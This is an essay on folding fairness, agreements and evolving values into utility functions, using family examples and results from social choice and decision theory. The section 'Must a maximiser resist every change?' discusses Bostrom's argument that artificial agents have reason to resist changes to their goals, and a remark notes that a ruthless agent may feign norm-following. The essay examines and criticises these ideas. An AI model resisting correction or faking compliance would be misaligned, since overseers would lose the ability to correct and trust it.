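Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a simple rule to make things equal when luck has made them unequal. People apply the rule to whatever is still undecided, and many explained their second decision by saying it was the same as the first. If this is right, a function over histories that rewards equal overall chances would misdescribe them. We could write one that rewards the subject each time she evens out the remaining tickets, but it would score her own acts, whereas she says she is trying to be fair to the families.

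Other people do seem to care about the chances everyone had at the start. In *Just Luck*, Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013) studied what people consider fair after others have taken risks. They found that many participants considered only the opportunities people had beforehand, although most favoured some redistribution afterwards. If Ana's relatives are similarly divided, they might all agree to toss a coin for the house and then disagree about whether the loser deserves something.

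These experiments are good evidence that many people have strict preferences about chances, but they don't show whether such preferences are rational. Independence is supposed to be a standard for preferences, and people often fail to meet standards that they accept. The experiments also don't show how subjects describe the outcomes to themselves. A person who violates independence when the outcomes are described as "which family wins" may satisfy it when they are described as "which family wins, and how fairly". It would help to show subjects the figure of 65 per cent and see whether they changed their minds. None of those who explained their revisions in the survey mentioned any tension between their two decisions, so they may not have noticed it. But they may instead have noticed it and decided that evening out ten live tickets is a different act from evening out all twenty, even when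 it leads to different overall chances.

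## Can one person's goals contain a fair way of settling disagreements?

Ana wants her relatives to have a fair way of settling the quarrel over the house and whatever they quarrel about next, even though they will go on wanting different things. A coin toss would settle only one dispute. Someone who favours folding this preference into her utility function would offer her a ranking of histories that gives weight to what each relative wants, and a famous theorem supports this approach.

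### Adding everyone up

John Harsanyi proved the theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the paper that Diamond later attacked with his coin toss. Economists then allowed a "social welfare function" to take any form that suited a person's own value judgements. Harsanyi showed that a few modest requirements leave very little to choose. In the version economists now use most, they are:

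1. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so person i has an expected utility function uᵢ.
2. The overall ranking, such as Ana's ranking of what would be best for the family, satisfies the same axioms and so has a utility function U.
3. If everyone finds two lotteries equally good, so does the overall ranking. If someone finds the first better and nobody finds it worse, the overall ranking puts it higher.

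It follows that, up to a constant,

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where every weight w is positive. (Harsanyi himself assumed only the part about indifference, which allows weights of zero or below.)

We can see why in the two-person case by drawing each lottery as a point, with one person's utility on each axis. Both people are indifferent between lotteries at the same point, so U must assign those lotteries the same value. A half-and-half mixture of two lotteries lies midway between their points, and because U follows expected utility, its value there is midway between its values at the two points. Since this holds for every mixture, U changes at a constant rate in each direction, which makes it a weighted sum of the two people's utilities.

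So if Ana is consistent and never opposes a change that helps some relatives and hurts none, she acts as if she had a fixed rate for trading one relative's utility against another's. This conclusion does not apply to Machina's mother because her preferences fail the second requirement when outcomes are described simply.

The theorem does not supply the rates, but Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, narrow the choice. They treat people's utilities as comparable if one kind of change to the situation would add the same amount to each, as an extra euro might. For sufficiently varied preferences over lotteries, they prove that adding up comparable utilities always gives one of three rankings or a simple combination of them. The first comes from adding von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, as Harsanyi did. The second comes from rescaling everyone's utilities to run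 from 0 to 1 before adding them. The third comes from adding the logarithms of the utilities, which ranks options in the same order as multiplying the utilities. The three differ only in the unit, and Caradonna and Raines say that choosing a unit takes further economic or moral considerations.

### Splitting a dollar

The participant in the online discussion who invented the five siblings also used a dollar to show what a weighted sum leaves out. Suppose Ana and Marco must agree on how to split it, or else they will tear it up fighting over it. Each values money in proportion to its amount. If Ana gets x and Marco gets 1 − x, a sum with weights a and b is

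a·x + b·(1 − x) = b + (a − b)·x.

If a is larger than b, the sum is highest when Ana gets the whole dollar. If b is larger, it is highest when Marco gets it. If the weights are equal, x drops out and every split gives the same sum. Siblings who take 50 cents each therefore maximise the equally weighted sum, but they would also maximise it by splitting the dollar 90 and 10.

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed maximising the product of what the parties gain compared with having no agreement. Here both get nothing if they fail to agree, so the product is

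x·(1 − x) = ¼ − (x − ½)²,

which is highest when x is ½.

| Ana's share | Sum with equal weights | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 1 | 0.25 |
| 40 cents | 1 | 0.24 |
| 10 cents | 1 | 0.09 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |

Nash showed that this is the only solution that meets four conditions. It leaves no improvement that both would welcome, it gives people in identical positions the same result, it doesn't depend on the units of anyone's utility, and it doesn't change when we remove unchosen options. Measuring Marco's utility in units half as large doubles every product in the table, so the best split stays the same.

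A defender of weighted sums could remove the tie by dropping the assumption that the siblings value every cent equally, but someone would still have to decide that the weights should be equal, and in which units. If each sibling's utility is the square root of their share, a sum with equal weights selects 50–50. With weight a for Ana and b for her sibling, the sum is largest when Ana's share is a²/(a² + b²), so doubling her weight gives her 80 cents, while the product still gives her 50.

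Nash's rule measures each person's gain against what happens if they don't agree, so a threat can change the result. Suppose Marco can destroy 20 dollars of Ana's money at no cost to himself, and will do so if they don't agree. Any agreement saves Ana 20 dollars, so the product is (x + 20)·(1 − x), which is highest when x is 0. Marco gets the whole dollar because he made a threat. A rival rule by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky gives each person the same fraction of the most they could have gained. Ana could gain at most 21 dollars and Marco at most 1, so (x + 20)/21 = 1 − x, and Ana gets about 4½ cents. Measuring gains from a point that excludes threats would help, but the siblings would then have to agree on what counts as a threat.

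Most people seem to find something like Nash's rule fairer than adding. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked adults in the United States to pick the "best compromise" from three proposals that a hypothetical health department was considering for three equally large groups. The proposals would shorten waiting times or journeys, lengthen lives, or make medical visits cheaper. For example, one proposal might save the groups $1, $101 and $101 per visit, while another saved each group $51. The first is better if the savings are added, since its total is 203 rather than 153. Multiplying them makes the second better, with a product of 132,651 compared with 10,201.

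When the two methods disagreed, they chose as follows, out of 216 answers in each condition.

| Visual aid | Chose the highest product | Chose the highest sum | Chose the remaining proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart showing sums as areas | 165 | 26 | 25 |
| Chart showing products as volumes | 145 | 38 | 33 |
| Both charts | 158 | 24 | 34 |
| No chart | 116 | 37 | 63 |

Participants preferred the product to the sum even when the chart made the sums easier to see. The answers without a chart are harder to interpret, because when sum and product favoured the same proposal, participants chose it in only 56 of 132 answers without a chart, compared with 97 of 132 with the area chart. When the product disagreed with a sum that included a penalty for inequality, participants also preferred the product, at every penalty size Moore and colleagues tested.

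These people were judging other people's conflicts, were given the benefits as numbers, and had nothing at stake themselves. The word "compromise" may also have made them less likely to choose a proposal that left one group with a single dollar. Ana could reasonably take the results as a sign that her relatives would accept a rule like Nash's for a stranger's house, but they may not accept it for their own.

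### When each side brings its own idea of fairness

Suppose Ana and her cousin decide to share the house and need to divide up the twelve months of the year. Ana thinks a fair division is six months each. Her cousin nursed their grandmother for years, and he thinks nine months for him would be fair. Both are sincere, and each has folded fairness into their own utility function, which counts their own months and subtracts two points for every month by which the division departs from what they think is fair. If the cousin gets c months, then

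Ana's utility = (12 − c) − 2·|c − 6|
Her cousin's utility = c − 2·|c − 9|.

Neither wants all twelve months. Ana would turn down a seventh month, because she would gain one point from it and lose two. But her favourite division is six months each, and his is nine for him and three for her, so they still disagree about three months.

An equally weighted sum of their new utilities doesn't settle the disagreement. Between six and nine months, Ana's utility is 24 − 3c and her cousin's is 3c − 18, so the sum is 6 for every division in that range. This is the same problem as splitting the dollar, except that they are dividing three months. If one person's weight is any larger, the sum is highest at the division that person considers fair. They could compromise and give her cousin seven and a half months, but he could object that this treats a claim he earned as a bargaining position, so they still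 need a fair way to choose between their ideas of fairness.

One participant in the discussion of the dollar example made a similar complaint about every method of combining preferences. The participant argued that a person's method is just another of their preferences, and nobody else has to accept it. The example's inventor granted that each altruist might have a different method, but saw no reason why people shouldn't look for considerations that would persuade all of them. This is a good answer, but it describes a conversation between several people. Ana can include her own standard of fairness in her utility function today, but if she wants a standard that her cousin could also accept, its content depends partly on what he says.

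A defender of folding in can still assign high utility to every history in which the relatives reach an agreement they all consider fair. This represents Ana's wish correctly, but it helps her little in the argument about the months, because she would have to know which agreement they would all consider fair before she could use the function to decide what to propose.

### Choosing how to choose

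The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock noticed in 1962 that any group choosing a decision rule needs a second rule for making that choice, a third for choosing the second, and so on. One way to stop the regress would be to find a rule that the group would still end up with if it used that rule to choose among rules.

Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, defines when a rule for making group choices would choose itself. Such a rule, called a social choice function, picks one option from any finite list, given how everyone ranks the options. Koray supposes that people care only about results, so they rank the available functions by what each would choose. A function is self-selective if it picks itself when people use it to choose among functions. If two functions would choose the same option, people are indifferent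 between them, and the function need only pick itself under at least one way of breaking the ties. A function is universally self-selective if it passes this test for all possible preferences and against every finite set of rivals.

An example from Koray and Slinko, in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, has 19 voters and four options.

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
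| 4 | a | c | b | d |
| 4 | b | a | c | d |
| 5 | c | a | b | d |
| 6 | d | b | a | c |

Option d has the most first places, so it wins under plurality voting. In a runoff between the top two, c beats d by 13 to 6. Option b would beat each of the others in a two-way vote, so any rule that always elects such an option picks b. The Borda count, with 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, gives a 36 points, b 33, c 27 and d 18, so it picks a. Since the voters care only about results, they rank the four rules as they rank the four winners. If they vote on which rule to use, each rule therefore selects itself, and they still have no agreed rule.

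In other cases, a group that uses a reasonable rule to choose between rules will reject that rule. Suppose the first two of three people rank five options in the order a, b, c, d, e, and the third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. With 4 points for first place and 0 for last, b gets 9 points and a gets 8, so the Borda count picks b. A dictatorship by the first person would pick a. Two of the three prefer a to b, so if the group uses the Borda count to choose between these two rules, it chooses the dictatorship.

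Koray proved that this kind of failure is nearly unavoidable. The result covers functions that are unanimous (they pick an option that everyone ranks first) and neutral (they ignore the options' names). With at least three options, such a function is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one person's favourite always wins.

The test is very strict, since a rule has to defeat rivals that no reasonable group would consider. Koray and Slinko therefore let a constitution exclude some rules beforehand. If it excludes only rules that can pick an option everyone likes less than another, the only alternative to dictatorship is to set aside all such options and always choose whichever of the rest one particular person likes least. Neither rule would appeal to Ana's family. The family would also have to agree on the constitution first. Moreover, Ana objects to dictatorship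 as such, while Koray's voters do not.

Requiring less of a rule gives better results. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) requires only that people using a rule wouldn't vote to replace it, not that the rule would choose itself. In its model, a change to the status quo passes if at least s of n voters support it. Each voter knows how likely she is to favour future changes, but not yet what the changes will be. The rule s is self-stable if, for every other threshold, fewer than s voters would prefer that threshold to s.

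Suppose three of five relatives each favour any given change with a probability of one half, and the other two with a probability of one tenth. Under majority rule a change needs three votes, and changes seldom pass because two relatives nearly always vote no. The three would prefer a threshold of two, which is close to majority rule among themselves, and they have the votes to introduce it. But once two votes are enough, the two cautious relatives can vote to raise the threshold again. Given these probabilities, the only self-stable threshold is four. The cautious pair like that one best, and the other three can't find a fourth vote to lower it.

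In some societies, no single threshold is self-stable. Barbera and Jackson therefore also consider constitutions (s, S), in which ordinary changes need s votes and changing s needs S. Such a constitution is self-stable if fewer than S voters prefer any given alternative to s. They prove that every society has at least one. If s is the threshold that one particular voter likes best, and changing it requires everyone's consent, that voter will always refuse. My five relatives can keep majority rule if changing it takes four votes.

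The journal version, *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), calls constitutions that use one rule for both purposes "dangerously simplistic". California had a worse arrangement. Until 2000, school bonds there needed two thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement. That year, Proposition 39 lowered it to 55 per cent and passed with 53.4 per cent.

Self-stability explains why a rule survives, but it doesn't make the rule fair. A bad constitution may last because one stubborn person benefits from it. Self-stability also depends on the combination of all the voters' preferences, so Ana can't tell from her own utility function whether the family's rule will last.

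### Keeping an agreement that no longer pays

Suppose everyone in the family promises to accept an arbitrator's decision about who owns the house, and the arbitrator gives the house to the cousin. Ana then finds a loophole in the will. If the house is worth 10 to her and keeping her promise is worth 6, she will use the loophole. If keeping her promise is worth 60, she will keep it this time, but she would still break it for a prize worth 61.

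Giving the promise infinite weight would stop her, but it would violate the continuity axiom. Even a tiny chance of breaking her word would then outweigh the house, her health and everything else she wants. Most of us think a promise may give way in an emergency, so a finite weight isn't a fault in itself. But it requires her cousin to trust a calculation he can't see, and the temptations in that calculation can change after he has done his part.

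The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that people achieve their own aims better as constrained maximisers than as straightforward ones. A straightforward maximiser keeps an agreement only when doing so benefits her at the time. A constrained maximiser keeps fair agreements with people she expects to keep them too, even when she could gain by cheating. She does better because others will make agreements with her.

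How large the advantage is depends on how well people can read each other. Take the prisoners from before, who each get 3 if both keep quiet and 2 if both confess, while a lone confessor gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Let half the population be constrained. When two constrained people meet, they recognise each other with probability p and keep quiet. Otherwise they confess. When a constrained person meets a straightforward one, there is a probability q that she trusts him and he exploits her. On average,

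a constrained maximiser gets 2 + ½p − ½q
a straightforward maximiser gets 2 + q.

Constrained people do better on average than cheats if p is more than three times q. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, constrained people average 2.3 and cheats average 2.2. If people are harder to read, so that p is 0.6 and q is 0.3, constrained people average 2.15 and cheats average 2.3.

Critics have replied that even if it is to your advantage to be the kind of person who keeps agreements, it may still not be rational to keep a particular one. *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith's 2024 essay about how to treat beings with different values, mentions a well-known case by Derek Parfit. A man stranded in the desert can get a lift only if the driver believes he will pay her once they reach the city, but when they arrive, paying gains him nothing. Carlsmith remarks that paying looks like a mistake, but one made by people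 who "end up rich, or alive-at-all". A commenter on the essay pointed out that a ruthless agent can also keep up a reputation for following norms and then break them when it can get away with it, which is the risk that Gauthier's q represents.

Folding the constraint into a utility function can reproduce everything a constrained maximiser does, by adding points for keeping agreements with people who keep theirs. But if she really had that extra goal, she would no longer find confessing more attractive, and the situation would not be a prisoner's dilemma. Gauthier claimed that people can have reason to hold back from pursuing their goals even though those goals have not changed.

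In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls contrasted two kinds of agreement that differ in whether they would survive a shift in the balance of power. A modus vivendi is much like a truce. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century each thought that a ruler should uphold the true religion and repress heresy. When they tolerated each other, they did so because neither side could win, and either might have stopped if it had become strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, people with different religions and philosophies accept the same political principles as right, each for their own moral reasons, and would go on accepting them if their own group came to dominate.

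Ana's cousin could use Rawls's contrast as a test by asking whether she would still accept the arbitrator's decision if she controlled the family's money and had the better lawyers. She might accept it for most prizes because she gives fairness a large weight, or because she holds a principle she won't trade at all. If she kept the agreement only to avoid a fight, it would be a truce. Her utility function over histories would look the same in all three cases until the balance of power changed.

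### Other people's backyards

People can also live with disagreement by dividing up what each of them gets to decide. Carlsmith imagines humans who love paperclips. Unlike the Clippy of his title, a hypothetical AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips, they are kind and law-abiding, and they spend their own money filling their own garages with paperclips. A liberal neighbour might find the hobby pointless but would leave it alone, as they would someone's stamp collection or religion. Carlsmith calls wishes about what others do within their own sphere "meddling preferences", and says that rankings of whole worlds tend to contain a lot of them. For example, a ranking that places more beautiful worlds higher includes a preference about how beautiful the neighbour's garage is.

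Folding in seems to face a problem here, since it requires Ana to rank whole histories, including what happens in everybody's garage. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay replied that wanting people to do as they please in their own homes is itself one of our values, so a utilitarian who counts everything we value will count this too. (The commenter meant the values we would have after reflection, which raise problems of their own.) Carlsmith agrees that someone could rank worlds by how well people respect boundaries, but says such rankings are rare in practice.

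The commenter is right that the utility function can include respect for boundaries. As with the ban on lying, it matters whether Ana wants fewer violations overall or objects specifically to committing them herself. Another commenter worried that if an AI maximised respect for boundaries, people would start calling whatever they wanted a boundary to get its help.

People also have to agree on where boundaries lie before they can respect them. They can disagree about whether a tall new building that blocks the neighbours' sunlight crosses a boundary, and Carlsmith asks whether a state may tax rich lovers of paperclips to help poor lovers of staples. In the dispute over the grandmother's house, the relatives disagree about whose property it is, so respect for property won't help them until they have settled that.

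### One book, two readers

Even when everyone agrees on the boundaries, respecting them can conflict with giving people what they all want. Sen showed this in 1970 with an example about *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, retells. There is one copy of the book. A prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let his lewd neighbour enjoy it. The neighbour would like to read it, but would enjoy it even more if the prude had to. Their rankings are

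prude: nobody reads it ≻ the prude reads it ≻ the neighbour reads it
neighbour: the prude reads it ≻ the neighbour reads it ≻ nobody reads it.

Whether the prude reads the book or nobody does is the prude's own business, so "nobody" should rank above "the prude". Whether the neighbour reads it or nobody does is the neighbour's business, so "the neighbour" should rank above "nobody". But both of them prefer that the prude read it rather than the neighbour, so "the prude" should rank above "the neighbour". We have gone round in a circle:

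the prude ≻ the neighbour ≻ nobody ≻ the prude.

Sen proved that no method of combining preferences can accept every possible set of preferences, respect unanimous preferences, and let each person decide at least one matter of their own. In his example, a prude has wishes about both his own reading and his neighbour's. This is awkward for anyone who wants to put all of a person's preferences into one utility function, because both wishes belong in it equally. Respecting unanimity gives both wishes full weight, but the neighbour's right to read requires us to ignore the prude's wish about the neighbour's reading.

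John Stuart Mill would have ignored the prude's disgust because it doesn't count as damage to the prude's interests. As Green explains, Mill distinguished people's interests from their mere preferences, and thought a group should be free to act as long as it didn't damage an outsider's interests. Green proves that Mill's principle and the unanimity principle nevertheless approve exactly the same changes under certain conditions. Among other things, people must care only about their own and each other's interests, and must support any change that serves their own interest and that everyone else favours. The two principles are most likely to approve different changes where people have the kind of preferences Carlsmith calls meddling.

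Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, gives priority to individual rights and examines the consequences. In his model, a social outcome is a list with one entry per person, such as what that person reads. Individual and social rankings of lotteries over these lists all follow expected utility. Individual sovereignty requires that if two lotteries differ only in what happens to one person, say Ana, the social ranking of them matches hers.

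Mori also assumes that nobody cares how their own outcome is correlated with other people's. Ana is indifferent between two lotteries if they give her the same chances and everyone else the same joint chances. Her utility then splits into a self-regarding part, which depends on her own entry, and an other-regarding part, which depends on the rest of the list. Mori proves that, under these assumptions, society satisfies individual sovereignty if and only if its utility is a weighted sum, with positive weights, of people's self-regarding parts alone.

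We can apply this to the book if each person has a copy. Suppose the prude loses 1 if he reads it and 2 if his neighbour does, while the neighbour gains 1 from reading it and 2 if the prude reads it. These numbers reproduce the rankings above. Counting only the self-regarding parts leaves −1 for the prude's reading and +1 for the neighbour's, so whatever the weights, the social total is highest if the neighbour reads and the prude doesn't. Counting all their preferences, the prude then has −2 and the neighbour has 1. If the prude read and the neighbour didn't, they would have −1 and 2, so both would prefer that. Mori accepts the result and gives up respect for unanimity, along with Harsanyi's third requirement.

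In Mori's theory, wishes about others can still influence the weights. If there are at least three people, and everyone's concern for others follows what those others want for themselves, three further axioms determine society's weights. They require society to ignore concerns about people the choice doesn't affect, to adopt any ranking that everybody shares, and to disregard who holds which preferences. The ratio between any two people's weights must then be the geometric mean of the ratios that everyone, including those two, would use.

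Suppose Ana weighs herself, Marco and Inês equally. Marco counts Inês at one eighth and the others at 1, and Inês counts Marco at one eighth and the others at 1. Society's weight for Marco is the cube root of 1 × 1 × ⅛, which is ½. Inês also gets ½, and Ana gets 1. Ana now offers to give up 1.05 units so that Marco and Inês can each gain 1. By each person's own weights, the offer is worth 0.95 to Ana and 0.075 to each of the others. Society's total changes by −1.05 + ½ + ½ = −0.05, so society rejects an offer that all three favour. Mori acknowledges that a society that bases its weights on people's feelings about each other also adopts their prejudices, and may give more weight to someone with many friends.

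That concern is close to Dworkin's worry about double counting, but including every preference also causes a problem. Mori reports that, in a similar model, Maya Eden and Paolo Piacquadio found that if society ranks an outcome higher whenever it raises anyone's total utility, the ranking depends almost entirely on people's wishes about others rather than their wishes for themselves.

Mori's model excludes some concerns about fairness from the start. The brother with the Super Bowl ticket cares how his outcome compares with his brother's, so his utility doesn't split into the two parts that the theorem needs. Mori extends the theorem to cases where resources are limited, but sovereignty is weaker in them. If exactly one cousin can have the house, any decision about who gets it affects more than one person, so individual sovereignty doesn't help the family decide.

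## Can wanting your values to develop be something you want now?

Ana hopes to have better values at seventy than she has now. Unlike her relatives, who can tell her what they think is fair, her older self can't tell her anything. People who say they want their values to develop may mean any of three things. Ana may want to acquire a particular value, such as greater kindness. She may want her values to change only in good ways, such as through argument and experience, and not through flattery or a head injury. Or she may want her older self's preferences to be satisfied, whatever they turn out to be.

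All three can go into her present utility function over histories. Let x(h) cover everything else Ana wants today. Let K(h) be how kind she is at seventy in history h, let B(h) be the number of times her values change by a bad route, and let S(h) be how well her later life satisfies the values she then has. With positive weights k, r and s, the three wishes become

kindness: U_now(h) = x(h) + k·K(h)
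good routes: U_now(h) = x(h) − r·B(h)
later satisfaction: U_now(h) = x(h) + s·S(h).

The wishes sound alike, but each of these histories disappoints a different one.

| History | K | B | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing a friend makes her kinder, but she is then too ill to help anyone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A drug slipped into her coffee makes her kinder, and she happily runs a shelter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Careful arguments persuade her that charity is pointless, and she enjoys her money | 0 | 0 | 1 |

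Kindness is the easiest to include, since being kind at seventy is a fact about a history, like being able to play the piano. To include the wish for good routes, Ana has to decide today which routes are good. She must also decide whether to weigh a bad route against other things, as the polite guest weighed his manners against the size of the slice, or to rule it out altogether. This wish doesn't favour development, because a woman whose values never change after thirty-five satisfies it completely.

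Like Ana's wish that Marco do whatever he wants, the wish for later satisfaction needs a rate of conversion, this time from her older self's units into her own. (She could also satisfy it by acquiring tastes that are cheap to satisfy, which is a separate problem.)

### Must a maximiser resist every change?

According to a well-known argument, anyone who maximises a utility function should try to keep it as it is. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls this "goal-content integrity" and argues that an agent is more likely to act in future to achieve its present final goals if it still has them then, so those goals give it a reason to prevent changes to them. He is mainly concerned with artificial agents but also discusses people. He restricts the argument to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. If Ana runs only to stay healthy and learns that swimming would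 be better for her knees, she should switch, because running is just a means to her goal.

Suppose Ana's main final goal is to fund a music school. If her values stay the same, she expects the school and her other projects to be worth 10 units to her. If she becomes kinder, she will give some of her money and time to strangers, and her projects will be worth only 8. If she doesn't now value becoming kinder, she should resist the change, since 10 is more than 8. But if she values it at 3, the total is 8 + 3 = 11, and she should try to become kinder. She maximises her present utility in both cases. The argument shows only that a change in values may leave her other goals less fulfilled, and her wish to be kinder can outweigh that loss.

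Bostrom allows for this. He lists four kinds of situation in which an agent may deliberately change its own final goals:

- Others may trust Ana only if they can see that she values keeping her word for its own sake.
- Other people may have preferences about her goals, which she may want to satisfy or frustrate.
- She may have a final goal about her own goals, such as becoming someone whom compassion motivates.
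- Storing a goal may cost more than it is worth, if she will hardly ever have occasion to act on it.

The goal of becoming compassionate is nearly the same as Ana's wish for kindness. Bostrom also mentions people who decide to have a child. They may not particularly like children, but they expect to come to value this child for its own sake. They may want to become people who care about someone in that way. Or they may want the experience and social role of a parent, and accept the change in their goals as necessary for that. Both motives fit into a present utility function, but only someone with the first motive would object to a pill that provided the experience of parenthood without the love.

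The argument is still a problem for Ana's wish for good routes. Suppose funding the school is worth 10 to her, and a friend offers to explain why the money would do more good elsewhere. She thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the friend will persuade her, in which case the school gets nothing. Argument is a good route, so she would lose no points for changing her mind. But the school still counts in x(h), and its expected value falls from 10 to 6 if she listens. She should therefore avoid her friend, which someone open to argument would not do.

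Ana could fix this by assigning a value of more than 4 to hearing out good arguments. A neater solution is to make the goal conditional, so that she wants to fund the school only if she would still favour it after hearing the best case against it. If the friend persuades her, she then loses nothing by giving the money to someone else. This may be closer to what most people want when they support a cause, but Ana would have to treat many of her goals this way, and she may want some of them unconditionally, such as Marco being safe even if a clever argument would one day stop her caring.

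Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject the goal-preservation argument even for agents with no wishes about their own goals. They distinguish means-rationality, adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, choosing ends for good reasons. If Ana abandons the music school, it is no longer her goal. She therefore hasn't failed to take the means to a goal she has, so she hasn't violated means-rationality.

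This is persuasive if Ana simply drops the goal, but less so if she plans ahead. Suppose she books a hypnotist in May to rid her of the goal in June. In May she still wants to fund the school, and the booking makes it less likely that she will. So she can have a reason to keep the goal while she still has it. To justify the booking, she needs to want something else in May, such as to become kinder.

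### Planning for a taste you don't have yet

The strongest formal support for including wishes about one's later values in a present utility function comes from the economics of menus. A menu is a set of options from which a later self will choose. For example, Ana might buy a house for her old age with a garden, room for a piano, or both. She chooses the house now, and at seventy she will choose among the activities it allows.

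Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied how people rank such menus. Suppose Ana has a complete and transitive ranking of all the menus she could make from a finite list of options. Kreps's theorem requires two further conditions:

1. A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it.
2. If adding some options to a menu makes no difference to how good it is, adding them still makes no difference when the menu also contains other things.

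For example, if a chess table adds nothing to a house with a piano and a garden, it also adds nothing to a house with a piano, a garden and a pool. In symbols, with A, B and C for menus, ∪ for putting menus together and ∼ for indifference, the second condition is

if A ∼ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ∼ A ∪ B ∪ C.

Kreps proved that anyone whose ranking satisfies these conditions chooses as if she had a list of possible future tastes and valued a menu A by

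V(A) = the sum, over every taste t on the list, of the highest U(b, t) among the options b in A.

Here U(b, t) is the utility of option b to someone with taste t. For each taste she might develop, Ana takes the utility of the option on the menu that she would then like best, and she adds up these utilities.

Suppose she may turn out to be musical or outdoorsy.

| | Musical taste | Outdoor taste |
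|---|---|---|
| Piano | 3 | 0 |
| Garden | 1 | 2 |

Her three menus are then worth

piano only = 3 + 0 = 3
garden only = 1 + 2 = 3
piano and garden = 3 + 2 = 5.

If Ana knew what her taste would be, the house with both would be exactly as good as the better of the other two houses, because she would use only one of its two features. Her strict preference for having both therefore shows that she is uncertain. Each number combines how likely a taste is with how strong it would be, so the 3 for the piano could reflect a likely but mild fondness for music or an unlikely but strong one.

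This is an excellent result for a defender of folding in. Ana's ranking of houses is entirely a present preference, yet the formula evaluates each possible later self by that self's own standards. Her preference is a version of the wish for later satisfaction, and she doesn't need higher-level values to hold it.

However, the formula leaves out her other two wishes. In Kreps's model, the menu has no effect on which taste she later has. But living with a piano for thirty years might make her musical, and she may want that to happen or want to avoid it. To represent such a wish, we have to go back to having her rank histories, which include her later taste and what caused it.

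### Which tastes does she have in mind?

Kreps's theorem provides a list of tastes, but other lists may fit the same ranking equally well. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) gives an example of how different they can be. Suppose Ana cares only about how many of three amenities a house has, and always prefers more. Either of the following lists accounts for her ranking.

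| | Taste 1 | Taste 2 | Taste 3 | Taste 4 | Taste 5 | Taste 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Garden | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Workshop | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With tastes 1 to 3, houses with one, two and three amenities score 4, 5 and 6. With tastes 4 to 6, they score 3, 5 and 6. Under each of the first three tastes, the future Ana has one favourite amenity and is indifferent between the other two, whereas under the last three she is never indifferent. Since two lists with no taste in common rank the houses in the same order, it would be rash to say that either describes how she imagines her old age.

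Dekel and colleagues solved the problem by allowing menus to contain lotteries. A menu with two entries, the piano and a coin toss between the garden and the workshop, is worth 5 on the first list and 4.5 on the second. Adding a coin toss between the piano and the garden leaves the menu's value on the first list at 5, because under each of tastes 1 to 3 the best old entry is at least as good as the new one. But it raises the value on the second list to 5, because under taste 5 the new coin toss is worth 1.5 and each of the old entries only 1. We can therefore ask Ana whether she would pay a little for the extra entry, and her answer rules out at least one of the lists.

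More generally, they showed that the list is essentially unique if every taste on it obeys expected utility theory. Their basic theorem requires surprisingly little of Ana's ranking of menus. It has to be complete, transitive and continuous, she mustn't be indifferent between all menus, and she must not care whether she also gets the option of tossing coins between the entries on a menu. To get a formula that adds up the tastes, they also need a version of the independence axiom. (A 2007 corrigendum by the same three economists and Todd Sarver strengthened two axioms used for the more specific formulas, including the one that adds.)

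They also dropped the condition that a larger menu is never worse. Some later tastes can then count negatively, meaning that Ana would prefer her later self to be less satisfied if she had those tastes. This makes it more important that the list of later tastes be unique. In another of their examples, which doesn't use lotteries, two lists produce the same ranking of menus even though the same taste counts positively on one list and negatively on the other. From that ranking alone, we couldn't tell whether the person wanted to help the later self with that taste or frustrate her.

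Dekel and colleagues deliberately leave open whether Ana foresees these tastes. She may have the whole list in mind, or she may be unable to imagine her future situations but choose as if she had such a list. Kreps's formula can represent her choices either way, but she can use it to decide only if she has the list in mind.

### Hiding the hamburger

Sometimes people want fewer options. In an example from Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, someone choosing a restaurant in the morning would like to eat a vegetarian lunch but knows that she will crave a hamburger by noon. She may therefore prefer a restaurant that serves no hamburgers. Gul and Pesendorfer describe her with two utility functions. Her commitment utility u gives the value of an option when it is the only one available, and v measures how tempting it is. A menu A is worth

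U(A) = (the highest u + v in A) − (the highest v in A).

Say the vegetarian dish has a u of 4 and a v of 0, while the hamburger has a u of 0 and a v of 3. Then

vegetarian dish only = 4 − 0 = 4
hamburger only = 3 − 3 = 0
both = 4 − 3 = 1.

She orders the vegetarian dish when the menu has both, because its u + v is 4 and the hamburger's is 3, but resisting the hamburger lowers the menu's value by 3. If the craving had a strength of 5, she would order the hamburger, and the menu would be worth 5 − 5 = 0, the same as a menu with only the hamburger.

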